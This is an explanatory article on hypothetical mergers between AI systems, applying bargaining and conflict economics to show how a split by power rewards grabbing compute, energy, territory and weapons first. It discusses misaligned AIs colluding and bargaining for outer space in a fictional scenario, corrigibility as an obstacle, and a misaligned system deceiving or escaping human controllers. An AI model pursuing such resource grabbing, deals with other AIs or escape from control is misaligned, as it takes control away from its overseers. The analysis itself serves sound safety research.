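# Resource grabbing before a merger between AI systems

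## What it means for AI systems to merge and split by power

In a hypothetical merger between AI systems, two or more systems with different goals build a joint successor, give it everything they control, and leave it to pursue a weighted combination of their goals. Some writers on AI safety expect very capable systems to settle their conflicts this way instead of fighting, and they usually assume that the stronger side would get the larger weight. That rule may encourage resource grabbing before the merger, because a system could increase the weight given to its goals by becoming stronger first.

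Suppose two AI systems are about equally strong. One is aligned, meaning that it pursues what the people it works for want. The other is misaligned, and its goals conflict with theirs. Both expect to merge in a year, with each system's goals weighted by how a fight between them would go on that day. The aligned system could spend the year on medical research, or it could buy chips and lock up electricity supplies. The misaligned system has a similar choice, and each knows that the other has it. Whether they should work or compete for a stronger position depends on how the merger would divide things between them.

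### The steps of a merger

The two sides first compare forecasts of how likely each would be to win a fight and how much the fight would destroy. They then bargain over how much weight their shared successor will give to each side's goals. They design the successor together, and each inspects it to make sure that it will pursue only the agreed combination of goals. Finally, they transfer their assets to it, such as chips, money, factories and data. They could do this gradually, at a site that both can watch, and shut themselves down once the successor holds everything.

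The proposal goes back to *trade or merge?* (2008), which Wei Dai posted to SL4, a mailing list where programmers and futurists discussed advanced AI. Dai started with two companies that want to cooperate by either trading or merging. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because neither company knows what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds to agency costs, the losses that arise when managers do not act as the owners would wish. Dai argued that AI systems could merge without a lasting increase in agency costs. They would create a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scores for how good each outcome is by one side's standards). They would need to check this AI only once, during construction, which he thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he was right,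 any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single one.

### What the weights do

In the simplest version the successor maximises

U = w1·U1 + w2·U2

where U1 and U2 are the original utility functions and the weights w1 and w2 add up to 1. The formula has a respectable pedigree. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restate and extend, concerns parties who share the same beliefs. Any plan that leaves no way to help one of them without hurting another maximises a sum of this form, for some choice of weights. The theorem does not settle which weights to choose.

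Suppose U1 counts paperclips, U2 counts thumbtacks, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The weights work as an exchange rate. The successor gives up a paperclip whenever it can have more than one and a half thumbtacks instead. If an ore deposit could yield either 100 paperclips or 200 thumbtacks, the successor makes thumbtacks, because 0.4 × 200 = 80 and 0.6 × 100 = 60. But if every deposit can yield equal numbers of either, the successor makes only paperclips, even though thumbtacks have a weight of 0.4.

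This happens because each side in the example values its millionth item as much as its first. If each additional item mattered less to them, the successor would divide the ore between them. With logarithmic utilities, where each doubling of output is worth the same amount, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would divide it 60 to 40. A weight therefore differs from a share, which is the part of the merged system's resources or goals that ends up serving one side. How a weight translates into a share depends on the shape of the utility functions and on what the resources are good for.

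Dai noticed the difficulty within two months of his first post, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). He imagined one AI that scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another with the same scoring for staples. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if, for instance, they fought a ruinous war or each converted half the universe. A successor that adds up the two scores would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, even if the difference were tiny. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. It should agree only if the merger gives it something close to a 50% chance of achieving its goal, but no weighted sum can rank a coin flip between two outcomes above both outcomes.

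A lottery over weights fixes this. The sides bargain over a probability distribution, draw one set of weights from it, and build those weights into the successor. In the paperclip and thumbtack case, the successor might have a 0.6 probability of caring only about paperclips and a 0.4 probability of caring only about thumbtacks. Each side then has the same chance of getting everything as it would have had in a fight, without the damage. After the draw, the successor is an ordinary maximiser. Both sides have to give up control of their assets before anyone learns the result, because whoever loses the draw would want to back out.

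Differences in belief can also keep AIs from merging. Dai gives the example of a locked safe. Two AIs each value the contents at 3 units, and trying a combination costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Separately, each would try its guess and expect 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance of being right. It would expect only 1.35 units from trying either one and would leave the safe shut, so the two would not merge.

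Critch and Russell found that efficient agreements between parties with different beliefs resemble bets. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob, who is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Splitting it gives each of them 20, while giving all of it to whoever guessed the colour correctly gives each an expected 27 by their own beliefs. To be efficient, the robot therefore has to shift its priorities over time toward the party whose predictions turn out better, which it cannot do with fixed weights. Two AI systems that disagree about who would win a war might likewise prefer weights that depend on later evidence.

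### The values handshake

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the idea a catchier name in his essay *The Hour I First Believed*. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) carried the essay on April 2 of that year, with "value handshakes" among the five concepts that it asks readers to understand. In the passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Values handshakes*, a paperclip-making AI from Earth meets a thumbtack-making AI from the Andromeda galaxy. If both agree that the first would win a war with 60% probability, they can rewrite themselves into an agreed "child" that converts the universe into paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. (As the arithmetic above shows, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce that mix only under particular assumptions about the utility functions.)

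Alexander gives several reasons for superintelligences not to fight. Either side might lose and disappear. Both would put resources into weapons that they could have used for paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left weak enough for a third party to destroy, and the loser might do something terrible before it disappears. If both sides can predict the result, there is little point in fighting. He also thinks a merger is better than a treaty giving each side half the universe, since a merged system could put every resource to its best use without trading and would present a united front to outsiders.

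A simple calculation from the economics of conflict supports the core of this. Bargaining theorists call what each side would get without a deal its disagreement point, and for two armed rivals that is usually the expected result of a war. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, assumes that the rivals have already paid for their weapons and that the loser of a war suffers extra harm. If the prize is worth 100, the harm to the loser is 20 and the odds are 60 to 40 in the stronger side's favor, war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52 to the stronger side and 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20 = 28 to the weaker. Any settlement that gives the stronger side between 52 and 72 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. Dislike of risk also favors settling, as do diminishing returns, because a winner who takes everything has more than it can use well.

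### Why power sets the weights

A division of 60 to 40 lies inside that range, but so do 55 to 45 and 70 to 30. The calculation shows that both sides can accept a split by power, in which each side's share equals, or rises with, its chance of winning, but not that they must choose one. Writers propose splitting by power partly because the alternatives work poorly. Utility functions have no common unit, so if one side multiplies all its scores by ten, its behaviour stays the same but the weighted sum tilts heavily in its favour. According to the forum post *Gains from trade*, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford looked for a single rule for settling negotiations or merging moral theories, and mainly discovered how hard the problem was. Every method of setting weights had defects. Both sides can at least try to estimate the odds of winning a war, and a side that could do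 better by fighting has no reason to agree to a merger.

A system's disagreement point depends on more than its odds of winning a war. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional scenario in which an aligned American system, Elara-3, bargains with two misaligned ones, Agent-4 and the Chinese Deep-2. Shortly before the talks, the misaligned pair put their chance of taking over the world at 10%, yet they get three quarters of outer space. Elara-3 and the humans behind it dread the deaths that a war would cause, and they prefer a small certain share to a gamble. Deep-2 gets two thirds of the misaligned pair's portion because it has more compute and the trust of a stronger government. The scenario is one forecaster's judgement about a plausible bargain, so it is weak evidence about what real systems would do, but it illustrates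 how a side can gain by making war more frightening as well as by improving its odds.

To reason about the odds, economists use a contest function, a formula that turns each side's arming into its chance of winning. Arming means any spending that raises a side's odds in a fight, whether or not it produces anything else, so a data centre that designs both medicines and cyberattacks counts. A common version, which Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use, is

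p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

where a and b are the two sides' arming and p is the first side's chance of victory. The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in arming raises the odds. If one side has armed to a level of 60 and the other to 40, the first wins 60% of the time when m is 1, about 55% when m is one half and about 69% when m is 2. Skaperdas and Vaidya can also add a term for advantages such as favourable geography or better military technology, which tilt the odds even when both sides spend the same.

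Hirshleifer pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the output of such a formula can be read as either a side's probability of victory or its share of the prize. In a split by power, each side's probability of victory becomes its share. A side can be a single AI system, but it can also be a coalition, meaning a group of AI systems and any humans they serve that bargains as one party. A coalition has its own arming and its own odds, as Elara-3 and the United States do in the scenario.

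In Skaperdas's account, each side first chooses how much to arm, then decides whether to fight or negotiate, and neither can enforce a promise about arming. The year before the merger in the opening example has the same structure, and how much each side grabs during that year depends on the division it expects at the end. Some writers reply that capable systems would merge at once, so there would be no such year.

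### What a merger would require

No AI systems have merged in this sense, and it is uncertain whether any could. They would first need goals that can be combined. The post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that AI systems look increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, in which case merging their utility functions makes little more sense than merging those of two humans. However, *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that language models treat uncertain outcomes much as a utility maximiser would in theory, and that they consistently pick the outcome they rate highest in open-ended decisions. This makes it more plausible that a model has a utility function, but a function inferred from its choices may miss things it would care about in a situation as strange as a merger.

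Both sides would also need a way to check the successor. The same sceptical post compares AIs reading each other's code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans, and argues that they would first need much better interpretability (methods for working out what a neural network is computing). Dai would presumably reply that a new system built in the open is easier to inspect than an old one. Even so, building a successor that reliably has the intended goals is the alignment problem again. In *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of an earlier AI Futures Project scenario, Gatlen expects advanced AIs to distrust even the successors they build for themselves, and finds a deal between systems of very unequal power implausible.

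The transfer of assets must also be binding. Otherwise, whichever system hands over its chips last could keep them and attack. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able and willing to break it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the parties keep their separate goals instead of fully merging, and they build a fourth system, Consensus-1, to enforce the division. Even this takes close to a year of manufacturing chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first months, the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power because they have no less drastic way to verify compliance.

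An aligned system may face an obstacle that its rival does not, because many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, that is, to let humans shut them down or change how they work. As *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* observes, a system that accepts such control, for itself and for its successors, seemingly cannot merge with one that does not. The misaligned system in the opening example would give its assets to a successor that the other side's humans could later rewrite.

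## Why a split by power rewards grabbing resources first

Suppose two AI systems could overcome these obstacles, and both expect to merge in a year and split the result by power. The merger will divide 100 units of resources between their goals. Before then, each side can spend other resources of its own on arming, which it can't recover. Both sides are risk-neutral, so they value a 50% chance of 100 units as much as 50 units for certain. If they spend g1 and g2 on arming, side 1 would win a war with probability g1/(g1 + g2), which is the contest function described above with a decisiveness of 1.

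### The incentive to arm

Each side's share of the prize equals its odds, so after paying for its arms side 1 has

100 × g1/(g1 + g2) − g1

If neither side arms, they have equal odds and get 50 each. No other outcome gives them a larger total, because arming affects who gets the prize but not its size. But if side 2 is unarmed, side 1 can spend one unit, win with certainty, and finish with 99. Side 2 can foresee this, so it will arm too. If side 2 spends 4, side 1 does best by spending 16, which wins it 80% of the prize and leaves it with 64. If side 2 spends 9, side 1 does best by spending 21, which leaves it with 49.

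Each side keeps arming as long as one more unit of arming gains it more than the unit it uses up. An extra unit raises side 1's part of the prize by about 100 × g2/(g1 + g2)², which comes to 25/g when both sides have armed to the same level g. At a level of 10, another unit of arming gains 2.5 units of the prize, so both sides continue. At 25, it gains exactly one unit, so they stop. Each side therefore arms to 25, gets half the prize and nets 25. Together they have used up half of what they were competing for, and their odds are the same as if neither had armed.

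Neither side gains if it alone stops arming. Against a rival that arms 25, a side nets 25 by also arming 25, about 23 by arming 35, 22.5 by arming 15, and nothing by not arming. If 0 and 25 were the only choices, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off if neither armed, but each would do better by arming whatever the other did, netting 75 instead of 50 against an unarmed rival and 25 instead of nothing against an armed one.

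In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) derive this result for rivals who have no higher authority to enforce a promise not to arm. If both sides in the example could trust such a promise, each would gain 25. The calculation treats arming as pure waste, which is too pessimistic for resources such as chips that would still be useful after a merger.

### Luck and the number of sides

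The less a war depends on luck, the more each side arms. With the general contest function, each side puts 25m into arms, where m is the decisiveness, and nets 50 − 25m. If m is one half, each side puts in 12.5 and nets 37.5. If m is 2, each puts in 50 and nets nothing. The formula fails when m is above 2, because each side would put more into arms than it won and would do better to drop out, so no fixed level of arming is stable.

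In a derivation that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, a higher m means that the outcome of a war depends less on chance. Under a split by power, a more predictable war gives each side more reason to arm, because extra chips that would reliably decide a war gain more in the bargaining than extra chips that would only slightly improve the odds. This complicates one of Scott Alexander's arguments for merging, that war has little point when both sides can predict who would win.

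The race could be worse if the sides set the weights in their successor's utility function equal to their odds of winning. In the earlier example, the successor made only paperclips when their weight was 0.6, and it would do the same at 0.51. A side with a tiny lead in arming would then get everything, so each side would keep trying to arm slightly more than the other. The lottery over weights described earlier avoids this.

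Adding more sides also increases the total spent on arming, although each side spends less than it would against a single rival. When n equal sides split a prize of 100 units according to their odds of winning, each spends 100(n − 1)/n² units on arms. Four sides spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total, and each nets 6.25. Ten sides spend 90 in total, and each nets 1.

Coalitions would reduce the waste. If the four sides paired off into two coalitions, and each acted as one side, total spending would fall back to 50. The members of a coalition might then compete over how to divide its share. Garfinkel and Skaperdas include this infighting in their model and find that stable groups still make the conflict less severe overall.

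### Expecting a merger instead of a war

If a merger splits resources by each side's odds of winning a war, the model in Skaperdas implies that two sides expecting a peaceful merger would arm more than two sides expecting a war. Suppose that a war would destroy 40 of the 100 units and leave 60 for the winner. Sides that expected to fight would be competing for a smaller prize, so each would arm only 60/4 = 15. With even odds, each would expect 30 units from the war and would net 15 after subtracting what it put into arms.

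If the two sides split the resources peacefully according to their odds of winning a fight, each puts 25 units into arms instead of 15, because each percentage point of odds is worth a full unit instead of 0.6. Both sides are still better off, ending with 25 units each instead of 15. The merger saves 40 units from destruction, but the two sides waste half of that on additional arms.

A division that responded even more strongly to power could leave both sides worse off than war. Suppose each percentage point in a side's odds of winning were worth 1.5 units, so that a side with 60% odds would get 65 units and the other 35. Each side would put 37.5 units into arms and net 12.5, which is less than the 15 it would expect from fighting. Skaperdas points out that a side facing such a rule might commit in advance to war and rule out negotiation. He considers the case abnormal because the settlement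 would have to depend more on arms than the war does.

Whether a merger leads to more arming than war also depends on where the arms come from. In another model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas present, the sides contribute whatever they do not spend on arms to a common pool, as merging AI systems might. If each side starts with 50 units and a war would destroy 40% of the pool, each spends 25 units on arms whether it expects a war or a split by odds. The destruction makes victory worth less, but it equally reduces what a side loses by holding resources back from the pool. The arming leaves 50 units in the pool, so each side gets 25 from a merger or, on average, 15 from a war.

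In the same model, being better at useful work can leave a side with a smaller share. If one side can produce four times as much as the other from each unit it keeps for production, each unit it puts into arms reduces its output by four times as much. It therefore arms half as much as its rival and gets a third of the pool. An aligned system that could make rapid progress in medicine would give up more by turning to weapons than a less productive misaligned system would, so it might get the smaller share under a split by power.

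Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, reach a similar conclusion about peace talks from a model in which each side hides whether it has armed. Talks make any given dispute less likely to end in war, which makes arming less dangerous. If the cost of arming is neither very high nor very low, enough additional sides arm that war becomes more common overall.

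### Dividing what peace saves

Splitting by odds is only one way to take power into account. Many theories of bargaining start from the disagreement point and divide what the two sides gain by agreeing. In the example, a war would leave 60 units and an agreement saves the other 40. If each side gets its expected payoff from war plus half of the savings, its part of the prize is 60 times its odds, plus 20. A percentage point of odds is worth 0.6 units, as in a war, so each side puts 15 units into arms. But each now receives 50 units and nets 35.

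If the sides divide the prize equally regardless of power, another unit of arming brings in nothing. Neither side arms, and each keeps 50.

| What both sides expect | Arming by each side | Net gain for each side |
|---|---|---|
| A war that destroys 40 units | 15 | 15 |
| A merger with shares equal to the odds | 25 | 25 |
| A merger that gives each side its war payoff plus half of what peace saves | 15 | 35 |
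| A merger with equal shares, whatever the odds | 0 | 50 |

Skaperdas covers all three kinds of merger with one formula. A side's share is γ times its odds of winning a war plus (1 − γ)/2, where γ is the weight the rule puts on power. γ is 1 for a split by odds, 0 for equal shares, and 0.6 for an equal split of the savings from avoiding war, because 0.6 is the fraction of the prize that would survive one. Each side puts 25γ into arms and nets 50 − 25γ.

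The formula also applies when the sides are unsure which rule they will use. If both think a split by odds and an equal split are equally likely, they act as if γ were one half, so each puts 12.5 into arms. AI systems that had never merged might well be in this position, and even a moderate chance of a split by power would give them a reason to start grabbing resources.

More destructive weapons reduce arming only when the sides expect to share the savings. If a war would destroy 90 units instead of 40, those sides would arm only 2.5 units each, because little of the settlement would depend on their odds of winning. Sides that expected a split by odds would still arm 25 units each.

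### Land, guns and butter

Ordinary bargaining theory treats the possible outcomes as fixed, so any change of rule that helps one side hurts the other, and no rule can be ranked above another for everyone. In the early 1950s, John Nash extended the theory with his variable-threats model, in which each side chooses what it will do if the talks fail. These threats set the disagreement point, but making them uses up no resources, so the range of possible agreements stays the same.

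*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies threats that do use up resources. In its model, two sides claim the same land. Each also has some secure land and a stock of human capital, which it can turn into guns or labour. Land and labour together produce butter, with diminishing returns. After choosing how many guns to make, the two sides can fight for the contested land, in which case the winner takes all of it, or divide it by a rule that both expect.

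The three rules use two reference points. A side's threat payoff is what it expects from war. Its ideal payoff is the most it could get while leaving the other side no worse off than in a war. The split-the-surplus rule gives both sides the same gain over their threat payoffs. The equal-sacrifice rule has both sides give up the same amount from their ideal payoffs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves both sides the same fraction of the way from their threat payoffs to their ideal payoffs.

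In the 100-unit example, these rules all give the same answer. With odds of 60 to 40, the threat payoffs are 36 and 24, and the ideal payoffs are 76 and 64. Adding 20 to each threat payoff gives 56 and 44, and so does subtracting 20 from each ideal payoff. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which here goes halfway from the threat payoffs to the ideal payoffs, also gives 56 and 44. The rules agree because every unit that one side gives up is worth one unit to the other.

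With diminishing returns, the rules divide the land differently. Suppose a plot of land produces butter equal to the square root of its acreage, and ignore the labour that guns use up. A single owner of all 100 acres would produce 10 units of butter, so with odds of 60 to 40, the stronger side can expect 6 units from a war and the weaker side 4. The split-the-surplus rule gives the stronger side 64 acres, which produce 8 units, and the weaker side 36 acres, which produce 6. Each side is 2 units better off than in a war. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the stronger side about 61 acres, and equal sacrifice gives it about 58. With even odds, each side would get 50 acres under any of these rules. Raising a side's odds from 50 to 60 percent therefore gains it 14 acres under split-the-surplus, but only about 8 under equal sacrifice.

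The proof in Anbarci and colleagues uses this difference. It assumes that the two sides start with the same resources. Under any of the rules, they then build the same number of guns and each get half the contested land, and each gives up the same amount of butter for an extra gun. The rules can therefore differ only in how much land an extra gun brings.

Under split-the-surplus, a gun directly changes the division by raising its owner's threat payoff and lowering the rival's. Under equal sacrifice, it matters only through the ideal payoffs. The rival becomes willing to accept less land, so the owner's ideal payoff rises by what that extra land would produce. But a side at its ideal payoff already has most of the land, so a little more adds relatively little butter. In the square-root example with even odds, each side would accept as little as 25 acres, and its ideal is 75. One more acre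 adds about 58% as much butter to a 75-acre holding as to a 25-acre one. An extra gun therefore gains its owner about 58% as much land under equal sacrifice as under split-the-surplus.

When the two sides are equal, the incentive to build guns under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is a weighted average of the incentives under split-the-surplus and equal sacrifice. So the sides build the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Since each side gets half the land in every case, both are best off under equal sacrifice.

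This ranking can fail when the sides are very different, because the choice of rule then affects who gets more land as well as how many guns the sides build. A side may prefer a wasteful rule that favours it. In numerical calculations by Anbarci and colleagues, the ranking failed only when the sides differed substantially, and neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai–Smorodinsky was ever the best rule for both sides. High stakes also helped keep equal sacrifice at the top of the ranking.

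The result may explain why diplomats regularly condemn threats while their own governments buy weapons, a habit that can look hypocritical. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that such statements help maintain a norm against rewarding threats, and that the norm saves resources even though everyone still arms to some extent.

### When the sides gain from trade

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) gives conditions under which neither side would arm. In its model, two countries divide a resource, and each uses its part to make a different good. Each country can produce more butter with both goods than with one, so they trade. A war would end this trade and leave the winner with the whole resource but only one of the goods.

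Their gain from trade depends on how easily one good can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is lower when the goods are harder to replace. If σ is 3, half the resource with trade is worth about 71% as much as the whole resource without trade. If σ is 2, the two are worth the same, and if σ is 1.5, the half is worth twice as much as the whole.

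When σ is 2 or less and the countries are equally strong, neither wants to leave the other with only the least it would accept. Each wants more than half of the resource, but it also wants its trading partner to have enough to produce something. Its ideal payoff therefore does not depend on what the other could get from a war. Because guns cannot change the ideal payoffs, they do not affect the division under equal sacrifice, and neither country builds any.

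Under split-the-surplus, when σ is between 1.5 and 2, both countries may stay unarmed or both may arm, depending on what they expect. A country that armed slightly against an unarmed neighbour would get most of the resource but leave its neighbour with little to trade, so it does better to stay unarmed too. But if each expects the other to arm, both will. When σ is below 1.5, the rule would leave an unarmed country with enough to remain a useful trading partner, so arming against it is again worthwhile and both countries arm.

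The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over war, leads to some arming at every level of σ. The other rules also lead to some arming when σ is above 2. Equal sacrifice again causes the least and split-the-surplus the most, but all of the rules lead to less arming than an expected war would.

Two AI systems might be in a similar position if each controlled something useful that the other could not seize, such as the cooperation of a particular government. But if the winner of a war could take over the loser's chips and factories and run them just as well, neither side would gain much from letting the other keep operating. The incentive to arm would then remain under all of these rules.

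### Whether a stronger side would agree

So far the two sides have had the same abilities, so a rule that puts less weight on power has left neither of them worse off. Suppose instead that side 1 has better military technology and would win 80% of the time if both sides spent the same amount. Its chance of winning is then 0.8g1/(0.8g1 + 0.2g2), and a war would still destroy 40 of the 100 units.

| What both sides expect | Arming by each side | Stronger side nets | Weaker side nets |
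|---|---|---|---|
| A war | 9.6 | 38.4 | 2.4 |
| A merger with shares equal to the odds | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| A merger that gives each side its war payoff plus half of what peace saves | 9.6 | 58.4 | 22.4 |
| A merger with equal shares, whatever the odds | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The stronger side now prefers a split by odds, even though it is the most wasteful of the three mergers, and the weaker side prefers equal shares. Both sides do better under any of the mergers than in a war, so they have no reason to fight, but each has a strong incentive to argue for the rule it prefers.

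A side with a smaller advantage might willingly accept equal shares. If it would win 60% of the time with equal spending, a split by odds would lead each side to spend 24 units on arms, and the stronger one would net 60 − 24 = 36. Equal shares would give it 50. The saving on arms outweighs the loss in share as long as the stronger side's chance of winning with equal spending is below about 71%. The two sides would have to agree on equal shares before arming, because once the stronger side has armed, equal shares would give it 10 units less and save it nothing.

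A settlement also has to give a strong side at least as much as it expects to get from a war. If a war would leave 60 units, a side that has already armed and has a 90% chance of winning expects 54 from fighting, so it would reject an equal split of 50. The same is true at any odds above five sixths, or about 83%. If a war would destroy more than half of the prize, even a side certain to win would rather take 50 units than fight, although it might still hold out for more.

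The limit is a problem for equal shares even when the sides start out equal. If both expect an equal split and neither arms, one of them could buy a few weapons, attack, and take the 60 units that survive. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012) observe in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* that in this kind of model, some rules may have no stable peaceful outcome. In the 100-unit example, giving power a small weight in the split restores one. With a γ of 0.05, each side arms 1.25 and nets 48.75. If a side prepared to attack instead, its best choice would be to arm about 7.4, which would give it 86% odds of winning and a net gain of about 44. A small stock of weapons on each side is enough to deter the other, so the two can avoid almost all of the waste without disarming completely.

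Garfinkel and colleagues also consider institutions that protect part of the prize from both force and bargaining. If courts or treaties secured 40 of the 100 units in advance, only 60 would be in dispute, and a split by odds would lead each side to put 15 units into arms instead of 25. Their example is the border between France and Germany, where the two countries' forces repeatedly confronted each other in the decades before the First World War. People now cross that border without checks, and Garfinkel and colleagues attribute part of the change to the institutions that grew into the European Union.

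Where no institution can enforce a division, the sides have to rely on shared expectations about which deals are reasonable. Skaperdas argues that such norms can determine which agreement the sides reach among those they both prefer to war, and that different norms can lead rivals of the same relative strength to arm by very different amounts. Garfinkel and colleagues take the norm as given, but suggest that it may come from a history of peaceful relations or from how others settle their disputes. Two AI systems merging for the first time would have no such history with each other, and they might not find human precedents persuasive.

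## What each side would try to acquire

In the models above, whatever a side spends on arming is lost, but many real assets keep some of their value. A data centre makes its owner stronger and is still useful after a merger, while a stockpile of weapons is useful only for fighting or threatening to fight. A side can also gain power without creating anything new, by claiming a planet or winning over a government that supported the other side. What the sides choose to acquire therefore affects how much they have left to share, as well as who gets it.

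### Compute, energy and factories

With more compute, an AI system can run more copies of itself, do research faster, and attack or defend more computer networks. Power stations keep the chips running, and factories can replace what a war destroys. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. Compute, power stations and factories also have peaceful uses, so a merged system could use them to pursue the combined goals.

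In the 100-unit example, a race for chips wastes as much as a race for weapons, even if the chips keep half of their value after the merger. Suppose the successor divides this remaining value by the same odds as everything else. Each side then gets back half of what it spent on chips. Since each unit of chips effectively costs only half a unit, each side buys 50 units of chips, where it would have bought 25 units of weapons. The chips' remaining value raises the total to be shared to 150. Each side gets 75, subtracts the 50 it spent, and nets 25, the same as with weapons.

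The sides waste less in the race if they run out of money or of chips to buy. If neither could spend more than 30 units, each would lose only 15. A side wastes nothing on chips it would have bought anyway because they pay for themselves. But it can also waste chips it already has, by using them to plan cyberattacks when it could use them to design medicines.

Taking chips from a rival shifts the odds more than buying the same number of new ones. If two sides have 50 chips each and decisiveness is 1, a side that buys 10 more raises its odds from 50% to about 55%. If it takes 10 from the other side, its odds rise to 60%. Taking chips leaves the total unchanged, but both sides have to spend resources on attack and defence.

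Buying new chips is currently a fast way to gain computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continues, about half of the world's AI compute will always be less than nine months old, and a side that stops buying will quickly fall behind. Access to chip factories may therefore matter more than the chips a side already has. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a single Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in AI data centres. A side that depended on that company less than its rival did could improve its odds by disrupting it, although both sides would end up with fewer chips.

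### Who holds AI compute in 2026

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to a few American companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned about a quarter of it at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

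AI compute is also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

The companies that build the leading AI systems often rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power):

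| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs other companies' products, such as systems that choose which advertisements people see.

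Suppose that the split is by power, that the AI systems in each country bargain as one coalition, and that only compute matters. With 72% of the world's compute against 10%, the American coalition would win a fight 73% of the time if decisiveness were one half, 88% if it were 1, and 98% if it were 2. Nobody knows which value is closest to the truth, so even with a perfect count of chips, the two coalitions would have plenty of room to disagree about their odds of winning.

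Estimates of each side's compute are imprecise. If the systems of OpenAI and Google DeepMind split everything according to the compute they use, the median estimates would give OpenAI's side 52%, but the ranges around those estimates allow anything from 33% to 68%. Each company knows its own compute but would have to estimate the other's.

Large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders can use their electricity consumption to estimate how much compute they contain. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. But the 60 or so giant sites that were operating or under construction in July 2026 amount to only about 27% of the AI compute in use, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between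 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

Chip counts also don't measure how well each side uses its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips by their peak speed, which can differ a lot from their performance in real work. Better software can make the same hardware much more useful, and an outsider may not notice the improvement.

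Humans and companies still hold nearly all of this compute. Developers and cloud companies can switch an AI system off or give its chips to someone else, so for now most of the system's power belongs to the people who control it. A misaligned system would have to win them over, deceive them or escape their control before it had much to bargain with.

### Unclaimed territory

Most of the resources a merged system could eventually use are in space, and nobody has taken them yet. A side that reaches an asteroid or a star first may be able to keep it if talks break down, which improves its disagreement point. If it can build power stations or factories there before the merger, it also improves its odds of winning a war.

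Arriving first changes who holds the territory but adds nothing to it, and the race can use up much of its value. Suppose a mine on an asteroid would first be profitable in 2045. If one side plans to arrive that year, the other can claim the whole asteroid by arriving in 2044, when mining still loses a little money. The first side could then go in 2043. Each side has a reason to keep choosing an earlier date until the losses from going early are as large as the value of the mine. Because a lead of one day is as good as a lead of ten years, a rule that gives everything to the first arrival works like a contest with very high decisiveness.

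Space has many asteroids and stars, so a side that loses the race to one can still win the race to another. But the side with faster spacecraft might win nearly every race. Rivals could probably see large launches and construction projects but would find small probes harder to track. A claim to a distant star is worth little unless its owner can defend it or the other side respects it.

### Weapons and threats of destruction

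Weapons leave nothing useful for the successor. They raise a side's share by improving its odds of winning a war, but they can also raise it without changing those odds if they make war worse for the other side.

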